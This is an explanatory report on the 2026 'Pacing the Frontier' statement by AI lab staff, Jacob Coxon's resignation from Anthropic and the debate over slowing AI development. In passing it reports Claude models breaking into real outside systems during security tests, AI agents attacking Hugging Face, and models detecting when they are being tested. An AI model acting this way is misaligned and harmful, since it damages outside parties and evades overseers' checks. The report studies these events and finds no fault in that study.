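The hack probably brought the statement more attention, but the worry behind the statement was older. In June Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. The signatories do not mention Hugging Face in the statement, and few mention it in their personal comments. They write much more about competition between companies and about AI that does AI research. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more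 of his team's work every month. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, guessed that many people felt a general unease with several causes.

### What the signatories asked for

The text of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is less than 160 words long. The signatories begin by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better, but might not. They write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress, but the signatories see "a real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it. This is the only danger they spell out. They do not mention human extinction, which the Right to Warn signatories did mention in 2024.

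Pacing the Frontier then says that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. A person can agree with this and still think the current pace is safe. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not yet consider the pace dangerous, but that automated research could make it so within a couple of years.

The signatories then write that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone down together. This is why they do not simply ask their employers to be careful. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all of them might be safer if they all slowed down.

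The statement's only request is in its last sentence. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They do not name any tools, but governance tools would presumably include agreements and institutions, and technical tools ways to check that a competitor is keeping its promises. The request covers AI systems that help build other AI systems, not the use of existing AI in fields such as medicine.

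Some signatories have a very modest slowdown in mind. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that he and most of the signatories he knew were thinking of a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to declining to attach a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes both.

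Much of the public probably missed the difference. In CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

### Who organised it and how people signed

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, were involved in the statement, but news reports disagree about how much they did. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that they supported it, The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they helped organise it, and Notebookcheck describes them as the organisers. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

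Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, seems to have played an important part in the statement from inside the company. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a sympathetic commentator who described Wang and two colleagues as central to three recent safety efforts, including Pacing the Frontier. The commentator did not say who wrote what, so this is weak evidence that Wang chose the word "pacing". The organisers may have taken the word from Anthropic, which had argued in June that the world lacked tools to pace AI research deliberately.

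People could sign by name or anonymously. The public list gave an employer for each anonymous signatory but no name or job title. Colleagues could easily check named entries, but outsiders had to trust the organisers about the anonymous ones. The organisers knew at least some of the unpublished identities. For example, an OpenAI employee who posts online as "roon" signed with a real name, and said the organisers had decided the pseudonym was "cooler".

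Several signatories had taken part in earlier campaigns. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had signed the Right to Warn letter, as had William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who now worked at Anthropic. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who later left DeepMind over military work, also signed the statement. It could evidently win support both from people most concerned about military uses of AI and from those most concerned about losing control of it.

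### How many people signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved by a GitHub user on the evening of 28 July, has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The total reached 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, the figure that the software developer and blogger Simon Willison gives. In a post that thezvi quoted in October, Wang put it at 1,386. Most signatories had therefore signed within a week. According to Notebookcheck, later signatories included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence.

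The AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed. He searched the statement's website for each company's name and divided the number of results by the company's employee count on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces his figures, and the table shows them beside the saved list.

| Employer | On the saved list | Trask's count | Employees on LinkedIn | Estimated share |
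|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not estimated | not estimated | not estimated |
| Others | 18 | not estimated | not estimated | not estimated |

The percentages are rough, mainly because LinkedIn relies on what people write about themselves. Some former employees never update their profiles, some contractors list the client company as their employer, and some staff have no profile. There is a better source for Anthropic, which had 5,300 employees in September according to figures published around its stock market listing. LinkedIn showed more people than that in July, even though the company was growing fast. With 5,300 employees the share would be 10.3%, and the true figure for July was probably a little higher.

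The Google figure is the least reliable. The workforce figure of 10,219 is far too small to be the whole of Google, so it presumably covers DeepMind and perhaps some neighbouring teams. But the list also includes people from elsewhere in the company, such as a security executive at Google Cloud. Searching a web page can also count a person twice, for example if their entry reads "Google DeepMind, Google".

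Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees. That would be right only if the labs employed about 14,000 to 17,000 people in total, but LinkedIn shows about 26,000 at the three companies in the table. Wang may have defined lab staff more narrowly. The comparison between companies is much more reliable than the exact percentages. Even if OpenAI employed half as many people as LinkedIn shows, the share of its employees who signed would be 6.7%, still well below Anthropic's.

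These shares also mix very different jobs, since recruiters and salespeople signed as well as researchers. thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, who signed at a much higher rate than 4%. thezvi also noticed that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the only leading American lab missing from the prominent names. Many of the employees who did not sign may not have seen the statement in time, or may have agreed with it but preferred not to sign anything, so they should not all be counted as opposed.

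### Employee action or company lobbying

The signatories included Amodei and at least four other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the statement after it appeared. Anthropic pointed out that it had reached a similar conclusion in its own research the month before. OpenAI said that the world might one day need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman had already raised the subject with White House officials.

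The statement looks a lot like lobbying. The companies had a request for the government, and their staff added more than a thousand signatures to it. The request suited the companies commercially, because a slowdown that applied to everyone would hurt a leading company much less than slowing down alone, and might protect its lead. Some signatories worried about this too. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "a bit" conflicted because he was firmly opposed to regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI. He signed because he thought people would design a worse system if they waited for a crisis.

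But much of the evidence does not fit a campaign run by the companies. Gold reported that Meta declined to comment on the statement and that Google did not immediately respond. Yet more than a fifth of the first signatories worked for one or the other. Nearly a quarter of all the signatories signed anonymously, including dozens at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed by name. They may have been concerned about future employers, or simply about publicity.

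Many of the personal comments went well beyond anything the companies had endorsed. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe "much more likely". Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building AI smarter than people without knowing how to control it "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

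The statement is best understood as a joint effort by employees and executives who wanted the same thing from the government, so it is poor evidence of staff power. In February, Google and OpenAI employees had asked their companies to turn down particular military uses of AI, and the companies signed the contracts anyway. The July signatories asked their employers for nothing that would cost money or delay a model. In early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a major new model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the statement, wrote that no lab could "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported both events as part of a debate inside OpenAI over how fast to go.

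The statement is better evidence of what staff believe. Hundreds of serving employees said under their own names that their industry might lose control of its technology. Only one had signed the 2024 Right to Warn letter by name. Support from company leaders probably explains much of the change, since it is far safer to express a worry that the chief executive has just expressed.

### The argument over the wording

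The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless its development stops. Its president, Nate Soares, criticised the statement clause by clause. He thought it "decent by the standards of 2024" and praised the signatories for being clear about automated research and asking for help. His main complaint was that they made the danger sound much smaller than many of them believed it was.

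Soares wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20% or above 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it, and nobody would describe the situation as better commutes being "not guaranteed". He objected to the phrase "to realize AI's potential" because it assumes that the potential is good. He also thought "emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous, because the public would think of hacking incidents like the one at Hugging Face, while signatories could privately mean machines that replace humanity. Soares believed security measures and oversight would do little against an AI that could keep improving itself. He would have preferred the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

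thezvi, who endorsed the statement, conceded that the opening sentence was too soft and that Soares's version was more accurate. But thezvi thought that the word "stop" would have cost the organisers many signatures, and that the ambiguity was intentional and right. The signatories also describe their request as building on existing work to monitor new models. Soares read this as pretending to have things under control, while thezvi read it as a pitch to the White House, which had spent the previous two months restricting the release of some frontier models.

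The comments mostly support thezvi on the signatures, since the mild text let people with very different views sign. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but that a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing meant. These three probably would not have signed a call for the option to stop. By contrast, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who also signed, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

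One purpose of the statement was to show people at different companies how many others shared their concern. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, called this establishing "common knowledge". Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination would become possible once staff at different labs, and people in the United States and China, could see that the others wanted to slow down. A large number of signatures serves this purpose better than strong wording does. But more than 98% of the first signatories worked for four American companies, so the list was very weak evidence of opinion in China.

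Soares was still right that the mild wording had a drawback. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who was very happy to have signed, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, a figure he called very approximate. A member of Congress who read only the statement would not have guessed that any signatory thought this. The signatories' personal comments partly made up for this, but only 70 of the first 1,134 left one.

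The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving objected instead to the idea that a company cannot reasonably slow down alone. He argued that frontier research had become so dangerous that a company would be better off stopping regardless of what its competitors did, and that if one lab stopped, others would find it easier to follow. thezvi was not yet convinced, but was much less sure than two weeks earlier. If Irving is right, the signatories' account of competitive pressure gives their employers an excuse they should not have. Schulman took a position between the two, writing that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

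### The response in Washington

The statement quickly found supporters in Congress. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed it on 4 August and said it had more than 1,300 signatories. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), he also called for mandatory rules on AI, which the signatories had not requested, especially where AI affects national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity.

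Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in August, when he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and told them to pause AI development. He described the statement as a call by the companies' own top scientists for "a pause button". He also quoted each company's promises to stop or delay development if its models became too dangerous to control, and warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not. thezvi, who reproduced the letter, pointed out that the signatories had not called for a pause. Sanders nevertheless used their request to the government to put pressure on the companies, which the signatories had avoided doing.

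Legislators made other proposals that summer. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions a bipartisan bill that raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems. On 3 September, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) asked the labs to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing. The lawmakers who issued it were behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI. Their request was closer to what Schulman had wanted than to the Pacing the Frontier statement.

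The White House, whose help the signatories most needed, was much less welcoming. In September, the same week Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, President Trump dismissed the push for a slowdown as a conspiracy. Participants in a ChinaTalk *ModelTalk* podcast episode about that week also discussed a rebuttal from David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI. They considered whether product liability law could deal with the danger instead, and how much harm an 18-month pause would do by delaying cancer treatments.

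One of thezvi's readers commented in July that open letters from employees work when they pressure management, as the OpenAI staff's letter did in 2023, but that this one was aimed at a government that didn't want to give international bodies control over a key military technology. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that public statements by credible people give politicians cover to do things they would otherwise avoid. The first reader has been right about the White House so far, while Gottheimer and Sanders are reasonable examples of the second reader's point.

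### What has been built since

There is little sign that the US government has begun the international effort the signatories asked for. Most of the work since July has been proposals for how pacing might operate.

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggested starting with an agreement among American companies under the Defense Production Act, a law that can give companies limited protection from antitrust rules when they cooperate for national defence. The companies would share safety practices, follow a common procedure for delaying or slowing work, and fund an independent body to check their models. Hammond admitted that this plan put off dealing with China. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, published several options. One would require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. Another would require them to produce a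 safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe.

Any of these would need a way to check compliance. MIRI has researched whether a model's internal calculations can be repeated exactly, given enough information about how the lab ran them. If they can, an inspector could rerun a sample of the work a lab had declared and see whether the results matched. This might expose false reports, but it would not by itself find a training run that a lab had hidden completely.

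Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and writer, argued on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, which makes it hard to set a speed limit or to tell whether a company has broken it. He still preferred the term "pacing" to "pause". Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president of AI research, had written in her comment on the statement that any system would need rigorous measurements of risk and should avoid arbitrary thresholds. She thought such a system would be very difficult to design well, so work on it should start before anyone needed it.

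The most concrete step so far has come from the companies. On 12 September, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving third-party evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outside evaluators could eventually help verify a slowdown, because they can see models and records that competitors and governments cannot. For now, each company decides how much to show them, and evaluators who find a serious problem cannot make anyone slow down.

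## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pre-training at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026, six weeks after the Pacing the Frontier statement. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and he got far more public attention than the statement's 1,300 or so signatories had. Other researchers had left with similar warnings, but this time people still working at both companies, and at Google DeepMind, agreed in public. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

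### The week day by day

Sources disagree about when Coxon posted. Nolan dates the post to Monday, most other reporters to Tuesday 8 September, and Hiscott and Hendrycks to 9 September. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) links to the post, whose web address contains an identification number. X encodes the time of posting in that number, which shows that Coxon posted at four minutes past midnight on 9 September, Universal Time. In San Francisco, where he was based, it was 5:04 p.m. on Tuesday 8 September. Monday is therefore wrong in every time zone, while 9 September is correct in Europe and Asia.

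- **Monday 7 September:** OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns that the world is unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and says he expects developers to slow down voluntarily.
- **Tuesday 8 September:** Coxon publishes a thread of seven posts. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both lead research teams at Anthropic, back him that evening.
- **Wednesday 9 September:** Coxon gives interviews to Axios, CNN and the New York Times. Anthropic discloses a fourth case in which a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a security test.
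- **Thursday 10 September:** Bloomberg reports that Sam Altman has told OpenAI's staff he is open to slowing down. Pamela Mishkin announces the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff.
- **Friday 11 September:** Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind writes that he fears AI will kill everyone. Joe Benton explains why he left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier.
- **Saturday 12 September:** Amodei publishes his essay, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorse it.

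### What Coxon charged

Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of the thread. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He said the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives and senior researchers chose milder words for the press, but that he had heard them express fear in private.

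He wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic understood the stakes well, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. The criticism of Anthropic is harder to answer. OpenAI could try to make its staff take the danger more seriously, but Anthropic's staff already did, and in Coxon's view they saw their concern as a reason to keep going.

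As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, Coxon thought the two companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under. He did not accuse either of faking it. He called entering the final stretch of the race a "hubristic gamble", and thought a private company should not make that decision in its office chat. He was hopeful about agreements between American labs, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made more likely. But he doubted that the world was on course to prevent a global race, and said that preventing one might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving AI models, which went well beyond what most of the July signatories had asked for.

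Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, but he did not report any specific wrongdoing or release any documents. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was worried about the future, saying that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Unlike Frances Haugen, who had given outsiders thousands of pages they could check, Coxon offered his judgement of where the industry was heading. Fortune (2026) complained that the post left the public anxious and unsure what to do next.

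### His decision to leave

Coxon is British and studied at Cambridge. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on models including GPT-4o, according to ASCII.jp's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* (2026). He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises his interview with the Wall Street Journal and says he found the company's efforts sincere. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at most tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. He thought events might be out of control by the end of 2027.

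Coxon told the New York Times that leaving was "mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped". He described two pressures to Axios: competition was getting fiercer, and models were getting harder to monitor, partly because they now routinely detected when someone was testing them. He also thought that his colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive, and that it helped them justify pressing on.

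Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Employees' shares there don't begin to vest until six months, so he gave up all his Anthropic equity by leaving. He pointed out that he could no longer gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which is a good answer to anyone who thought the warning was marketing. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had just accused of gambling with people's lives. Four months is a short time to judge a company, but his charge against Anthropic was mostly about a strategy its leaders openly defend.

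### Colleagues who agreed in public

Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend). He replied 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, judging by the two posts' identification numbers. He wrote that Coxon was correct, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". In a follow-up, he said he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors.

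Hubinger's estimate covers the decade to 2036, while Coxon's warning covers the period to about 2030 and gives no probability. Some commentators conflated the two and reported a 10% chance of extinction this decade. Hubinger's figure was not unusual. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 10% chance that humans would lose control of advanced AI and that this would lead to extinction or something similarly bad. According to *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026), Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan probably damaged Anthropic more than his estimate did, because solving alignment was his job.

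Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted a thread shortly after 11 p.m. San Francisco time, saying he was writing in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Researchers, he added, had no reliable way to align AI systems, only ways to "nudge" them towards better behaviour. He gave no probability of his own in the remarks Nolan quotes.

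Staff at two other companies joined in later that week, also without giving probabilities. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to "slow down". On Friday Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all", through near-term risks, long-term risks or both. He also wondered whether the post would get him into more trouble.

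Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* lists four more current employees who spoke up within 72 hours: Anna Wang and Drake Thomas at Anthropic, and Jason Wolfe and Marcus Williams at OpenAI. Wang said she was writing in a personal capacity, and Zeteo asked how that could be so when she named her employers in the first sentence. The caveat makes clear that the company did not approve the statement, but readers mostly cared about these posts because of where their authors worked.

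*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also counts Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", among Anthropic's safety researchers. Benton says he had already left, so he does not belong on the list of serving staff.

The July statement did not mention extinction, and only a few signatories raised it in their comments, but in September current employees used the word "kill" in public posts. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the resignation fairly familiar and the replies from people still at the company more shocking.

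### What employees told the New York Times

The New York Times report carried by The Irish Times is the best account of what happened inside the companies that week. It quotes messages from a group chat of Anthropic workers, one of whom wrote of Coxon's comments, "It's what we've all been saying". Most of the rest is based on what employees told the reporters, who stated how many people each claim came from.

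| Claim | People behind it |
|---|---|
| Staff at several companies met in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, with the goal of organising | A dozen employees |
| After the Hugging Face hack in July, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered to discuss what to do | Nine |
| Some workers were urging top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards | Six |
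| Workers joked about having signed too many open letters, and joined too many AI safety chats, to keep track | Two |
| Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs | Two who attended |

The smaller groups probably overlap, since the reporters seem to have drawn most of them from the same dozen people. A dozen sources at several companies are good evidence that these conversations took place, but much weaker evidence of how many people took part. These labs employ many thousands of people, and those who are organising are more likely than their colleagues to talk to a reporter.

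The six accounts of appeals to executives matter most here because the July signatories had appealed only to the government. By September, some staff were asking their own bosses for a pause.

### People who had already left

Coxon's post also prompted people who had left quietly to explain why. Benton had left Anthropic in late August to join METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. On 11 September he wrote that AI companies were underinvesting in safety, and that one of them could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Benton wanted the companies to disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement, report safety incidents and near misses, and meet minimum safety standards that independent assessors would check (Rai, 2026, *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*).

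Josh Engels had left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR at about the same time, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He gave his reasons on 12 September. Two days later Bilal Chughtai, who had also worked on safety at Google DeepMind, announced his resignation. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) quotes his post, in which he wrote that he "earnestly" believed AI had the potential to kill everyone. Coxon and Hubinger had also used the word "earnestly".

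Benton and Engels had decided to leave in August, before Coxon's post, so it cannot have caused their departures. It seems to have persuaded them to say why in September, adding what Hirschman calls "voice" to their "exit".

### How the companies answered

Anthropic did not respond at first, but by Thursday a spokesperson had told Bloomberg that the company had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", and that it built models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. The spokesperson also said the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way for companies to pace the release of powerful models. This did not really address Coxon's fear of what might happen while a company was training a model, before any release.

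OpenAI referred reporters to Pachocki's essay and said it had slowed parts of its model development and paused some internal training. It had stopped much of its development for two weeks in August to strengthen its defences after the Hugging Face hack, according to CNA's *Altman tells staff OpenAI is open to slowing AI development*. But on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told journalists that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

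At the staff meeting Altman said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. He warned that some labs might not agree to take part. His offer therefore depended on other companies. The people who described the meeting did not mention a date or a particular model that OpenAI would delay.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's non-profit board that week, made the bluntest statement of anyone in authority at OpenAI. He told Bloomberg that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

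Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He added that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company when he left and had been criticising the industry as a whole, according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. This was partly fair, since Coxon had said that Anthropic's safety work was sincere and had blamed the race for much of the problem. But in his thread, Coxon did not call Anthropic the most responsible company, and he named it as one of two companies that were not acting responsibly.

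### What pacing commits Anthropic to

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

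Coxon thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He believed the models of 2026 were capable enough that an extra year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models.
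2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which would give outside evaluators a desk, an access badge and a laptop, according to *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026). This was a real concession for a secretive company, but it did not oblige Anthropic to train its next model later or more slowly, or to stop training if the evaluators found a problem. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had.

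Amodei argued that the leading companies could keep their commercial advantage, and the United States its lead, in a coordinated slowdown. That is a good argument for coordination, but until competitors agree to one, Anthropic would still be moving at close to their speed, which is what Coxon had complained about.

Altman promised to match the first step, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the effort. Musk's endorsement was limited. He thought research was unlikely to slow down but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a finished model would do little about the danger Amodei had put first, because a company could still use the model internally to build the next one.

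In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei proposed legislation that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following such rules voluntarily. Employees had asked their executives for a pause in September, but Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

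He also admitted that being ahead helps Anthropic influence other companies but speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi, cited earlier as thezvi, replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was therefore encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thought this a bad trade because he considered even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

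### Why this resignation travelled further

Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that Coxon's post had more than 170 million views within about a week. X counts each time a post appears on a screen, so far fewer than 170 million people saw it. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's posts on leaving OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million in 48 hours for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Seniority cannot explain why Coxon's post drew so many more views, because he was a little-known researcher and Leike and Sharma had both led teams.

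The wording probably explains some of it. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", but from "a whole series of interconnected crises" and not just from AI. Gizmodo found the threat vague and mostly undefined, and the letter's footnote referred readers to a book on CosmoErotic Humanism. Zoë Hitzig and Caitlin Kalinowski, who left OpenAI in early 2026, had narrower objections, Hitzig to advertising in ChatGPT and Kalinowski to the Pentagon deal. Coxon said that AI could kill everyone and roughly when, which was easy to understand and repeat.

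The timing was also better. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that the Hugging Face hack and striking new results in mathematics had made people more receptive by September than they were to earlier warnings. Lichtenberg puts more weight on public anger about data centres. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said it was not a good thing to build them rapidly, and majority opposition had first appeared in February and March. But Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and got little attention, so hostility to data centres was not enough to make a resignation widely noticed. It may have mattered more for how politicians reacted.

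The replies from colleagues still at Anthropic may have mattered most. People usually dismiss such warnings as hype or as a former employee's complaints, and Hubinger's reply, within an hour and a half, made both dismissals difficult. We can't know what would have happened without it, though, and luck plays a large part in what spreads on social media. Some X users suspected a publicity campaign because on 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. ASCII.jp found no independent evidence that any political group or funder had organised Coxon's actions.

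Politicians from both parties responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, called for a new regulatory agency. The House of Representatives then began a seven-week recess, and according to Understanding AI, Congress was unlikely to pass any AI legislation before the new year.

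## Quit or stay: the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff and the case for a union

Jacob Coxon ended his resignation thread with an appeal to researchers still at the labs, asking whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", according to the text reprinted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. Two days later Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, acknowledged that many of them might be wondering whether to leave. She encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying", and announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group to help them.

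People inside and outside the labs argued for the rest of the autumn about whether to quit or stay. By November, some of those who wanted to stay were planning something like a trade union. US labour law would protect part of their plan, but much less than it would protect a dispute over pay. Their most ambitious idea, a pact between staff at competing labs, could break antitrust law.

### The argument over SURA

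Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many AI safety researchers read, set off the main exchange with a post called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally" and "raise awareness". By Alexander's definition, which thezvi quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, SURA means that a company that takes the danger seriously must stop, even if it expects the race to continue without it. It also means that the company's employees should quit, whether they work on safety or on making models more capable, and even if they think their employer is better than its rivals. Countries, too, should restrict AI without waiting for each other.

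Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts it will happen, so he wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), a critical reply by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes how it would work. The more careful companies race to build a lead. When AI is about to become really dangerous, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe, then release it just before less careful companies catch up. The plan needs careful companies with worried people in them. Alexander therefore thinks a campaign for those people to resign would wreck it, which is Hirschman's point that exit can weaken voice.

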